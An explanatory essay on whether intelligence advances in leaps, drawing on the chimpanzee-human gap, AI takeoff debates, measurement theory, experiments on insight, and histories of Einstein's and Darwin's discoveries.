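# Leaps in intelligence: what the gaps between animals and humans, and between ordinary people and geniuses, imply for AI

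## What would count as a leap in intelligence?

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived several million years ago, and their brains have the same general plan. Yet chimpanzees use simple tools and live in small communities in African forests, while humans have farms, cities, written mathematics and spacecraft. There is a similar but smaller contrast among humans. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and design early computers, had a human brain like anyone else's but did work that most people could not do however long they tried.

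People cite these two gaps as evidence in a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). If small changes to a brain brought such large gains, small improvements to an AI system might do the same, and might make it more intelligent than any human before developers and governments had time to prepare. Some forecasters expect this. Others think the gaps have causes that don't apply to AI, or look so large mainly because of how people measure them.

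An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train a model by having computers adjust those numbers repeatedly until the model does well on examples. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Scaling means building larger models and training them on more data with more compute. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

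### The argument from the two gaps

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and thought that most of the difference between the species lay in how the brain works, with size a lesser matter. Von Neumann, he added, did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size, although his scientific output was far more than twice the average. From facts like these one can build an argument about AI:

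1. A very large gain in ability occurred between chimpanzees and humans, and a similar one separates ordinary people from geniuses.
2. A small change in the design or size of the brain produced it.
3. Similar conditions hold above human level.
4. So similar gains may follow there, and AI developers may be the ones to obtain them.

People have disputed every step of the argument from human evolution. The research group AI Impacts reviews such arguments in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work). It cautiously describes the evolutionary case as a jump "in returns, if not in intelligence itself", and still finds the argument weak. Evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, and AI Impacts thinks it quite unclear that humans are disproportionately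 better at that than their earlier relatives were. Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, but each human may not be vastly cleverer. Perhaps the advantage belongs to groups of humans, who pass on what they learn through language.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that conditions above human level resemble those below it. In support, Yudkowsky argues that human minds seem to have much room for improvement. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and programmers write software with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows. He knows of no reason why better minds should become much harder to build just past the human level. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or culture, whereas AI developers aim at useful abilities all along.

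The argument goes back at least to Charles Darwin, who held in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the minds of humans and the higher animals differ in degree and not in kind. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. The posts were later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson argued that tools become effective through thousands of small insights from a large community, which leaves little room for one team to race ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide readership with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano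 (2018) restated the gradualist case that someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that this version will already transform the world. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that Christiano's gradual scenario is still much faster than any mainstream forecast.

### What can jump, and against what

A leap in intelligence may mean a large increase in what goes into a mind (brain tissue in an animal, training compute in an AI model), in its test scores, or in its effect on the world. A small change in one of these can easily come with a large change in another. For example, a student whose score on a medical licensing exam rises from 48% to 52%, when the pass mark is 50%, has barely improved but may now be able to practise medicine.

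It also matters whether the jump is over time or per unit of input.

| | Jump over time | Jump per unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Brains or training runs become much larger within a short period | Makes sense only against something further back, such as brain tissue per calorie or compute per dollar |
| **Test score** | This year's score stands far above the earlier trend | A little more tissue or compute brings an unusually large rise in score |
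| **Effect on the world** | Output or knowledge suddenly grows much faster than before | A little more tissue or compute brings a very large rise in what the mind gets done |

A developer who spends ten times as much on compute this year as last may produce a model far above the trend, even if each unit of compute adds no more ability than before. The chimpanzee comparison is mostly about how much ability is gained per unit. Brains grew slowly, over millions of years, but Yudkowsky stresses that the evolution of *Homo sapiens* did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size.

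A jump over time can be measured as a discontinuity, an advance that puts a stated metric far ahead of its earlier trend in a single step. AI Impacts expresses the size of a discontinuity as the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken to get as far. By one set of ratings, computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare across technology in general, and AI Impacts had verified around five such jumps. The calculated size depends on how one extends the old trend, which the group admits is a matter of judgement.

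Christiano judges takeoff by its effects on the world. Under his criterion, quoted in the transcript of an exchange between him and Yudkowsky, takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An AI model could beat every earlier test score by a wide margin without changing world economic output.

Measuring a leap in years of earlier progress doesn't work when the quantity being measured starts at zero. It stayed at zero until the first scooter, for example, so that scooter represented infinitely many years of progress at once. AI Impacts sets such cases aside, but they are close to what many people have in mind when they call humans unique. They mean a difference of kind, where one mind has an ability that the other lacks altogether, rather than a difference of degree, where both have the ability but one has more of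 it.

Differences of degree and differences of kind are less separate than they sound. A creature must hold at least four items in memory to recognise the pattern ABAB, so a small difference of degree in memory, between three items and four, becomes a difference of kind in pattern recognition. AI Impacts makes a related argument about technology, that if a new ability mattered much, it should also change a broader measure that was already above zero, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. If someone claims that only humans have some capacity, a critic can therefore ask which older measure changed when it appeared, and by how much.

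### What "twice as intelligent" could mean

Calling the gain "very large", as the first premise does, presupposes a scale. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by what one may do with their numbers, and *Frequently Asked Questions About Level of Measurement* gives his everyday examples. The hardness of minerals is an ordinal scale. Diamond scratches quartz and quartz scratches chalk, so the numbers are only a ranking. Celsius temperature is an interval scale, on which a difference of ten degrees is the same everywhere but zero is just the freezing point of water. Length and temperature in kelvins are ratio scales, which have a true zero.

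"Twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. In Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, and in kelvins they differ by less than 4%. The general rule, which *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) traces to Stevens, is to rely only on results that hold under every equally legitimate way of assigning the numbers. The ratio of two lengths, for example, is the same in inches and in centimetres.

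IQ scores can't be compared as ratios. They measure people relative to an average set at 100, and a score of zero would not mean an absence of intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Even a ten-point difference may not mean the same thing all along the scale; Stevens listed standard scores, which include IQ, under interval scales with a question mark. AI capability scores have the same problem. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives, as its example of an interval scale, a score calculated from which test questions a model answers correctly. The zero of such a score is arbitrary.

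On an ordinal scale, which gives only rank order, even comparing gaps is meaningless. If a mouse scores 1 on a test, a chimpanzee 10 and a human 100, the step from mouse to chimpanzee is 9 points and the step from chimpanzee to human is 90, which looks like a leap. Replacing each score with its base-10 logarithm gives 0, 1 and 2, which keeps the order but makes the steps equal. Without an independent reason to prefer one set of numbers, nobody can say whether a leap took place. Anyone who places mice, chimpanzees, ordinary people and Einstein along a line, as Yudkowsky does in a well-known drawing, has already assumed how large the gaps are.

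*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line over the years. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a program that gains 200 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 3.2 every year. It is therefore correct to describe progress in chess programs as roughly linear when measured in Elo and as exponential when measured in odds.

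People usually choose a scale by agreement. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that many ordinary scales rest on consensus about familiar reference points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and intelligence has no reference points that are as widely accepted. Another option is to measure things with a true zero, such as counts. There are about eight billion humans and a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, and that ratio is large in any units. But a headcount measures effect on the world rather than intelligence. Humans were also rare a hundred thousand years ago, when their brains were probably much the same.

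### A task of fifty steps

Even a well-defined measure can show a leap when the underlying ability rose steadily. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a worker gets each one right with probability *p*, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The worker then succeeds with probability *p*^50.

| Chance of getting one step right | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance of completing the task | Longest task completed half the time |
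|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.001% | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% | 693 steps |

The share of tasks the worker finishes barely changes as *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.90. It then climbs from one attempt in 200 to three in five as *p* rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Someone who tracks single steps sees a good worker become somewhat better.

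The last column differs again, because the length of task that the worker can manage grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, while the reliability of each step can only reach 100%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the same effect using the average time between failures, a standard engineering measure, which can go to infinity when a system becomes perfectly reliable at one kind of task, even if it still can't do other kinds at all.

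The leap in results is real, even though no jump in skill lies behind it. An employer who needs the whole task done gets nothing useful from the worker at 0.90 and a great deal from the worker at 0.99. But the size of the leap depends heavily on the assumption that every mistake is fatal. Whether mistakes can be repaired can matter as much as the worker's ability. A worker at 0.90 who notices and repairs half of all mistakes performs as if at 0.95, and succeeds about fifteen times as often as one who repairs none.

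Tests of AI models distort the picture in a related way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on one scale. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and the expected score is an S-shaped function of α(*C* − *D*), where the slope α reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. On a standard logistic curve with α = 1, if capability rises in steps of 2 from 4 below the difficulty to 4 above it, the scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Progress seems to surge in the middle and stall at the end, even though capability rises by the same amount at each step.

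### Faster, more numerous or better

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on problems that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, however long they have. Bostrom explains this last form by comparing it to the difference between humans and other animals.

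Speed and headcount have a true zero, so "ten times as fast" and "ten times as many" have clear meanings, but their benefits can differ greatly. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed would take a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one. Yudkowsky expects less from pure speed than from better ways of thinking, and remarks that the species with the fastest neurons is not the one that dominates the planet.

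The argument from the two gaps is mostly about quality, since a chimpanzee given a thousand years would presumably still not prove a theorem. Quality is also the hardest of the three forms to quantify. According to the guide, it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of an intelligence by a particular factor, partly because there are several ways to improve it. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the other two, so an AI that was at first superior only in speed, or only in numbers, might later become superior in quality too.

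## Does an insight arrive all at once in a person's mind?

People often describe solving a hard puzzle as a leap. They are stuck, and a moment later they see the answer and feel sure of it. This is called the insight experience, or "aha" moment. The mind may produce some solutions in a single step, or it may close in on the answer for minutes, with only the end of the process reaching awareness.

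### Sticks, bananas and nine dots

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied problem solving in chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War (*The Mentality of Apes*, German original 1917). One chimpanzee, Sultan, had two hollow bamboo sticks, each too short to reach a banana outside his cage. He tried for about an hour and gave up. Later, while playing with the sticks, he happened to hold them end to end, pushed the thinner one into the thicker one, and ran to the bars to rake in the fruit. To Köhler, this looked nothing like an animal slowly giving up movements that don't work.

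Köhler was a founder of Gestalt psychology, the study of how the mind organises what it perceives into wholes. Gestalt psychologists explained insight as restructuring. The solver starts with an unhelpful picture of the problem, gets stuck, and then suddenly sees how the parts relate in a new way, much as a line drawing of a cube can flip so that a different face seems nearest. Sultan's case is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because he already knew how to rake in food with one stick and found out how to join two while playing. The psychologist Herbert Birch reported in 1945 that most of his young chimpanzees, which had little experience of sticks, failed even to rake in food with one. After three days of playing with sticks, they succeeded quickly.

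The best-known human example is the nine-dot problem. Nine dots form a three-by-three square, and the solver must join them all with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Most people keep their lines inside the square, where no solution exists. In one solution, the first line starts at the top-left dot and runs along the top row to one space past its end. The second runs diagonally back through the right-hand dot of the middle row and the middle dot of the bottom row, stopping one space below the left-hand column. The third goes up that column to the starting dot, and the fourth runs diagonally through the centre to the bottom-right dot.

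*Intuition and Insight* (Zander, Öllinger and Volz, 2016) describes two rival accounts of what happens in such cases. On the special-process view, the solver has imposed a rule the puzzle never stated (stay inside the square), and drops that rule when the mind unconsciously changes how it represents the problem. On the "nothing-special" view, which the psychologist Robert Weisberg has long defended, people solve insight puzzles with the same memory and step-by-step search that they use for everything else. They try what worked before, notice that it fails, and try something different.

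Weisberg and his colleague Joseph Alba argued in 1981 that if people fail to solve a puzzle only because they lack one idea, giving them that idea should let them solve it. When they gave people the supposedly crucial clue, many still failed. Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson replied that a puzzle may require a good deal of other work as well as an insight. That is true of the nine dots, because few of the many ways to draw lines outside the square work.

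### Getting warmer

If people solve a puzzle by ordinary search, they should be able to feel themselves getting closer. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested this on 73 Canadian students, 39 of whom gave usable ratings. The students had up to four minutes for each of five algebra problems and five insight puzzles, and every 15 seconds they marked how near they felt to the solution on a line running from cold to hot. One puzzle concerned water lilies that double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60. On which day do they cover half of it? (Day 59.)

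In the last minute before a correct answer, the ratings rose gradually for algebra but hardly at all for the insight puzzles. The students were also poor at predicting which insight puzzles they would solve. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with their results in algebra but only 0.08 on the insight puzzles, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles and solved 34%. An outsider could predict each student's results much better by ranking the puzzles by how many students solved them (a correlation of 0.77).

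The difference in warmth between algebra problems and insight puzzles was real but modest. The correlation between type of problem and steepness of the rise was about 0.35. On the measure Metcalfe and Wiebe used, this means that when the same student solved an algebra problem and an insight puzzle, warmth rose more steeply on the algebra problem only about two times in three. In an earlier study by Metcalfe, warmth rose by no more than one point out of ten before 78% of the correct solutions. Wrong answers tended to follow a more gradual rise, so a growing sense of getting close was, if anything, a sign that the answer would be wrong.

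*The Penny Drops* points out that much of the early research was also circular, because researchers defined insight problems as those that require insight, and insight as what occurs when people solve them. Later experimenters therefore asked people after each solution whether it had come as an "aha", with mixed results. In *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018) found that people's sense of being near the answer, or "warmth", rose more suddenly when a riddle's answer came as an "aha" than when it did not. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016) asked people to work out how magic tricks were done and reported no difference in warmth between the two kinds of solution.

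### Looking for half-formed answers

Warmth ratings capture only the progress that people notice. In *Sudden Insight*, Smith and Kounios (1996) looked for partial progress in people's performance instead. They used speed-accuracy decomposition, a method from *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action* by Meyer, Irwin and colleagues. On some trials people answer in their own time. On others, mixed in unpredictably, they must answer as soon as they get a signal. Some of these hurried answers come from people who had just finished anyway, so the experimenters use the ordinary trials to estimate that share and remove it. This leaves the accuracy of guesses made partway through.

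If a solution builds up gradually, these midway guesses should beat chance, as they had in all earlier work with the method. But Smith and Kounios found little or no partial information in either of two experiments with anagrams. This is better evidence for a sudden step than any report that the answer felt sudden. Still, people usually solve an anagram in seconds by rearranging letters, and solving a riddle that takes an hour may work differently.

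Kenneth Bowers and colleagues (1990) reached nearly the opposite result with word meanings. They showed people three words and asked whether a fourth word linked them. "Salt", "deep" and "foam" all go with "sea", but "dream", "ball" and "book" have no obvious link. People judged better than chance which sets had a link, even when they couldn't name it. In another task, people saw up to 15 clues, one at a time, and guessed the answer after each. The clues for "square" started with "times", "inch", "deal" and "peg" (Öllinger and von Müller, 2017, *Search and Coherence-Building in Intuition and Insight Problem Solving*). People needed up to about ten clues, and their guesses got closer to the answer before they reached it. Bowers concluded that each clue activates related words in memory, outside awareness, until one becomes active enough to enter consciousness.

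The clue task may make progress look smoother than it is. Löffler and Topolinski (2023) explain in *The Accumulated Clues Task (ACT)* that Bowers put the strongest clues in the last three places, so guesses should improve towards the end whatever is happening in the mind. Averages can also hide jumps. If ten people each leap to the answer at a different clue, their average performance climbs steadily. In Löffler and Topolinski's German version, 100 people solved 66% of the lists, after about nine clues on average, but the solutions bunched at particular points. For "factory", many came at the opening clues, "chimney", "brick" and "corporation", and people who missed the answer there became much less likely to find it at all.

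*Graph-Theoretic Confirmation of Restructuring During Insight* (Durso, Rea and Dayton, 1994) addresses the problem of averages by following individuals. Ten people worked on a riddle in which a man asks a bartender for water, the bartender points a shotgun at him, and the man says "Thank you" and leaves. The answer is that the man had hiccups and the fright cured them. Every ten minutes, they rated how closely pairs of words were related, including two pairs that matter to the answer, "surprise" with "remedy" and "relieved" with "thank you".

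Solvers at first rated these pairs as unrelated. Eight of the ten began rating them as more closely related at least ten minutes before the solution, and nine showed a further jump at the solution. The researchers compare the solution to dynamite with "a long fuse". Solvers were asking yes-or-no questions throughout, so some of the early change may reflect what they learned from the replies. Still, the results show that a solution can feel abrupt even when the solver has already begun to see the relevant ideas as related.

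Each account explains only some of these findings. Restructuring explains the flat warmth ratings and the anagram results. *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* cites a finding that thinking aloud harms insight solutions more than analytical ones. Restructuring helps explain this too, because people can't describe a process they can't observe. Ordinary search and association explain why clues often fail to help, why people sense a link before they can name it, and why there is a build-up before the insight. Öllinger and von Müller combine the two accounts. They argue that Bowers's ten clues would activate many irrelevant words, so something must narrow the search. In their model, people search and associate within limits, and restructure the problem only after repeated failure.

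### When the feeling misleads

Sudden answers are right more often than answers worked out analytically. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021) gave more than 400 people puzzles in which one word must combine with each of three others, as "apple" does with "crab", "pine" and "sauce". They report in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* that answers were right 63% of the time when people said they had used insight and 38% when they said they had worked analytically. Scientific American describes four experiments by Carola Salvi, John Kounios and colleagues that showed the same pattern on puzzles including anagrams and picture puzzles.

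Part of insight's advantage in accuracy may come from which answers people submit. According to Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, people who solve by insight tend not to guess, and give no answer until the "aha" comes. Someone working step by step can offer a half-finished answer when time runs out, and such answers are often wrong. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, found that stronger "aha" feelings accompany correct answers on ordinary problems as well as insight puzzles.

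Psychologists can also produce the feeling of insight for wrong answers. In two experiments with 300 people in total, they exposed people to words on a theme, then showed them anagrams that resembled a word from that theme but had a different solution. Many people "saw" the wrong word and reported an insight, though a weaker one than for correct solutions. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?* (2022), the experimenters gave true hints that people could not report afterwards. With these hints, the odds that people described a correct solution as an insight were about 1.9 times as high. In those cases, getting useful information early made the answer feel more sudden.

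Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, directly tested whether the "aha" feeling is linked to restructuring. They gave 377 students four puzzles that involved moving matchsticks or coins, asked for the first move that came to mind, and later asked how much the solution had felt like an "aha". The feeling was strongest in people whose first move was already right. If it came from restructuring, it should have been strongest in people who began with a wrong move and then recovered. Of the 382 correct solutions, 218 came from people whose first move was right, so more than half the successes on these standard insight puzzles showed no sign of a wrong start.

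Wiley and Miller acknowledge that some students may have restructured the problem before they wrote down a first move. Even so, their proposal that people infer an "aha" from cues such as pleasure and how easily the answer came fits the false insights and the hidden hints well. Other researchers have repeatedly asked solvers which parts of a problem seem important, to see when the right idea takes hold. Some found stronger "aha" ratings when these judgments changed abruptly, and others found no relation. The feeling that an insight came suddenly is therefore weak evidence that it was produced suddenly.

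### Signs in the brain

Recordings of brain activity show abrupt changes near the moment of insight. In one set of word puzzles, a burst of fast electrical activity appeared over the right temporal lobe, above the ear, about 0.3 seconds before people reported an insight solution. *Illumination Onset*, a recent theoretical paper, cites work in which people followed a story and their brain activity changed rapidly about two seconds before they signalled an "aha". It also cites experiments in which electrical stimulation of the right temporal lobe increased the number of insight solutions, which suggests activity there helps produce them.

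A 2025 brain-imaging study, *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, links insight to a change in how the cortex represents the problem and to activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. This may be why people remember such solutions well. The study also supports the Gestalt idea that the solver comes to represent the problem differently. But a process that builds slowly to a threshold would also end in a burst and leave a changed representation, so these results don't rule out a gradual buildup.

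### Do insights need special ability?

Most of the people in these experiments were students or paid volunteers, and they solved a fair share of the puzzles. In *Intuitive Insight*, Beucler and De Neys (2026) examined how much deliberate thought the three-word puzzles require. In two experiments with 100 people each, participants first had to answer within eight or six seconds while holding a pattern of marks in memory, which left little capacity for reasoning. They then answered again with no time limit. About half the hurried answers and about two-thirds of the final ones were right. Roughly 72% of the correct final answers had already been correct in the hurried round.

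In the hurried round, people did best on puzzles whose clues were close in meaning to the answer, as expected if ordinary associative memory supplied the solutions. On the hardest puzzles, only about 30% of the correct final answers had come at once, so deliberation mattered more there. Everyone has associative memory, but to different degrees. People who ranged more widely in meaning when they listed animals tended to give more answers that were right from the start, with a correlation of 0.32.

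A striking insight can come from familiar knowledge too. Zander and colleagues give the example of Wagner Dodge, a firefighter in Montana in 1949. When a wildfire was about to overtake him, he lit a second fire in front of him and stepped into the burnt patch, where the main fire had nothing left to burn. He had apparently never heard of the method, but he already knew that fire needs fuel.

An insight can turn failure into success without any change in general ability. Someone stuck on the nine-dot puzzle can solve it after seeing that the lines may leave the square, with the same memory and reasoning ability as a minute before. This jump in results is little evidence of whether a slightly better brain would be much more intelligent. However, an idea that makes many problems easier, as calculus did, could matter far more than the answer to one puzzle.

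## Do major discoveries and inventions come in leaps?

Before the seventeenth century, mathematicians needed a separate trick for almost every curve whose area they wanted to find. Calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz built from the partial results of earlier mathematicians, replaced these tricks with a few rules that any student can apply. It is the standard example of a general insight, a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), a post in his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky listed insight, along with cascades and cycles, among the ways steady effort can produce sudden progress.

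### Cascades, cycles and insight

In a cascade, each advance makes a different one possible. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, records of debts, and then writing. Farm surpluses also supported cities, where some people could spend their whole lives thinking about one subject. Progress can speed up like this without anyone searching harder, because the next useful advance happens to be close to the last one. Yudkowsky admits that it is very hard to predict what will cascade.

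In a cycle, the same step repeats and its output becomes its next input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split more atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called *k*. If *k* is 0.9994, each neutron added from outside leads to about 1,700 neutrons in total before the chain dies out. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, about a tenth of one percent higher. At that value, the reaction doubles about every 1,160 rounds of splitting, which took two minutes in Fermi's reactor, until someone stops it.

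Many loops of improvement stay below the threshold. In a later post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs. If it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for more improvements, the total gain rises from 20% to 24% to 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

A general insight solves many problems at once. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually these special cases cover almost everything they meet, and general addition would bring them no further advantage. A person who understands addition doesn't need the special cases. But an insight can't be repeated for further gains, so Newton could not invent calculus again and get one twice as powerful.

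### Hanson's many small pieces

Hanson accepts that big ideas exist. On the podcast *Manifold* he described innovation as "a few elegant ideas and lots of messy details", and said that nothing works until someone works out the details. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Ideas that apply widely are rarer, and usually need many small supporting ideas before they are of much use.

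He had made a version of the argument years earlier, in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on a mailing list. If progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, he argued, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as the experts. Experts in fact need years of reading and practice, so most of what they know must be small insights. This is a good argument about expertise but a weaker one about leaps, because a field full of experts may still lack one big idea.

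Hanson's historical test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build even better ones, and he foresaw those tools in detail. But his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its inventions don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson took this to show that a few key insights are not enough. Yudkowsky replied that a computer helped with only part of the work, perhaps giving a 10% advantage, so the cycle stayed below *k* = 1. Hanson thought 10% was far too low, but Engelbart's failure is consistent with either explanation.

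In a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed looking at citations, which are easier to measure. Bigger advances attract more citations, so a field that advances in big lumps should have unusually unequal citation counts. But most fields have nearly the same distribution after one adjusts for the average in each field and year. Hanson notes that his opponents could still be right, because researchers might cite papers by their rank within the field. The best paper of the year would then get the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next or a thousand times better. He thinks this unlikely, though he grants that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans were big lumps.

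### Einstein from 1907 to 1915

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, did begin with a sudden thought. In November 1907, he was sitting at his desk in the patent office in Bern when it occurred to him that a person in free fall would not feel his own weight. He later called this the happiest thought of his life. Within weeks he had used it to argue that gravity slows clocks and bends light.

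He needed another eight years to turn the thought into a theory. In 1911 he calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight and got half the correct value. In 1912 he realised that he needed the geometry of curved spaces, which he did not know, and asked a former classmate, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, for help. Grossmann introduced him to methods that other mathematicians had developed over the previous six decades.

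Einstein's notebook from that winter contains equations very close to the final ones. He rejected them, apparently because he thought they disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak, and in 1913 he and Grossmann published different ones. With his friend Michele Besso, he checked the new equations against the orbit of Mercury, which turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain. The new equations accounted for only 18 of those arcseconds, but Einstein kept them for two more years.

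Einstein finished general relativity quickly after finding, in the autumn of 1915, that his equations did not handle rotation as he had believed. He returned to the approach he had dropped and presented four papers in Berlin between 4 and 25 November, correcting himself as he went. The third gave the right figure for the shift in Mercury's orbit, and the fourth had the final equations.

Einstein assembled general relativity from several pieces. One was his idea of 1907, and some of the others came from mathematicians who had no interest in gravity. Anyone who judged his progress only by his predictions for Mercury would have seen a leap in November 1915. The final equations fit on one line, but a reader needs years of training to use them, as Hanson's remark about the short page would suggest.

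### Darwin's notebooks

Charles Darwin remembered his main discovery as sudden. He wrote in his autobiography that when he happened to read Thomas Malthus's essay on population in October 1838, it "at once struck" him that the struggle for existence would preserve favourable variations and destroy unfavourable ones.

He had also kept notebooks at the time, and they suggest a slower process. In early 1837 the ornithologist John Gould told him that mockingbirds Darwin had collected on different Galápagos islands belonged to separate species. That July, Darwin opened his first notebook on how species change, and he soon drew a branching tree of descent. Over the next fourteen months he tried and abandoned several explanations, including the idea that species, like individuals, have a fixed lifespan. He also collected facts about inheritance, variation and the work of animal breeders.

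In the entry on Malthus, dated 28 September 1838, Darwin compared the pressure of population to a hundred thousand wedges, forcing some forms into gaps in nature and pushing weaker ones out. The psychologist Howard Gruber, who studied the notebooks in *Darwin on Man* (1974), pointed out that the next day Darwin wrote about the sexual curiosity of monkeys and gave no sign of thinking he had just solved his great problem. Darwin wrote down the theory as a short set of principles about two months later. He drafted a sketch in 1842 and a long essay in 1844, worked out why species diverge in the 1850s, and published in 1859.

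So Malthus gave Darwin a missing idea when he already had most of the others. The solvers of the bartender riddle had likewise begun to connect the right ideas before the answer came to them. Millions of people could have read the same essay, but few would have connected it to how animals evolve. Alfred Russel Wallace did, and he had also spent years collecting animals on tropical islands. He thought of natural selection during a fever in 1858, and later recalled that Malthus had prompted him too.

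In both cases, Hanson's account fits how the discovery came about, while Yudkowsky's fits its later effects. Once biologists had natural selection, for example, they could use it to explain the shape of a beak, the colour of a moth or the behaviour of a wasp.

### Simultaneous discovery

Darwin and Wallace are one of many such pairs. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions, including calculus, that two or more people had made independently. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had a list of 261. He found that scholars had repeatedly and independently noticed this pattern since the early nineteenth century. Merton thought the discoveries that needed explaining were those with a single finder. As John Hedley Brooke described his argument in the London Review of Books, most of these would have had a second finder if the first had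 not published. The legal scholar Mark Lemley goes almost as far in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, arguing that nearly all significant technologies had two or more independent inventors at about the same time, and that many of the exceptions began with an accident or experimental error.

Lists of examples don't show how common this is, and they leave out luck. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, following a suggestion by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, modelled it with probabilities. Suppose many people might make a given discovery, each independently and with a small chance. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events. If the average number of finders is λ, the chance that nobody makes the discovery is e^−λ, and the chance that exactly one person does is λe^−λ.

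If possible discoveries have an average of 1 finder each, about 37% have no finder and about 37% have exactly one. That leaves 26% with two or more. Since people make only 63% of the possible discoveries, the share of actual discoveries with more than one finder is 26/63, or about 42%.

| Average number of finders | Possible discoveries that nobody makes | Actual discoveries with more than one finder |
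|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

An average of 1 also implies that discoveries made independently by two people should be three times as common as those made by three. In Merton's collection the ratio was about 3.5. Simonton found that averages near 1 fit several such lists. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because historians can't list the discoveries that nobody made and often disagree about whether two people found the same thing.

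Measured rates for ordinary research are much lower. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, gathers several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, more than one team had independently worked out 2.9% of the protein structures. These figures match the top row of the table. The rate for US patents was lower still, about 0.02%.

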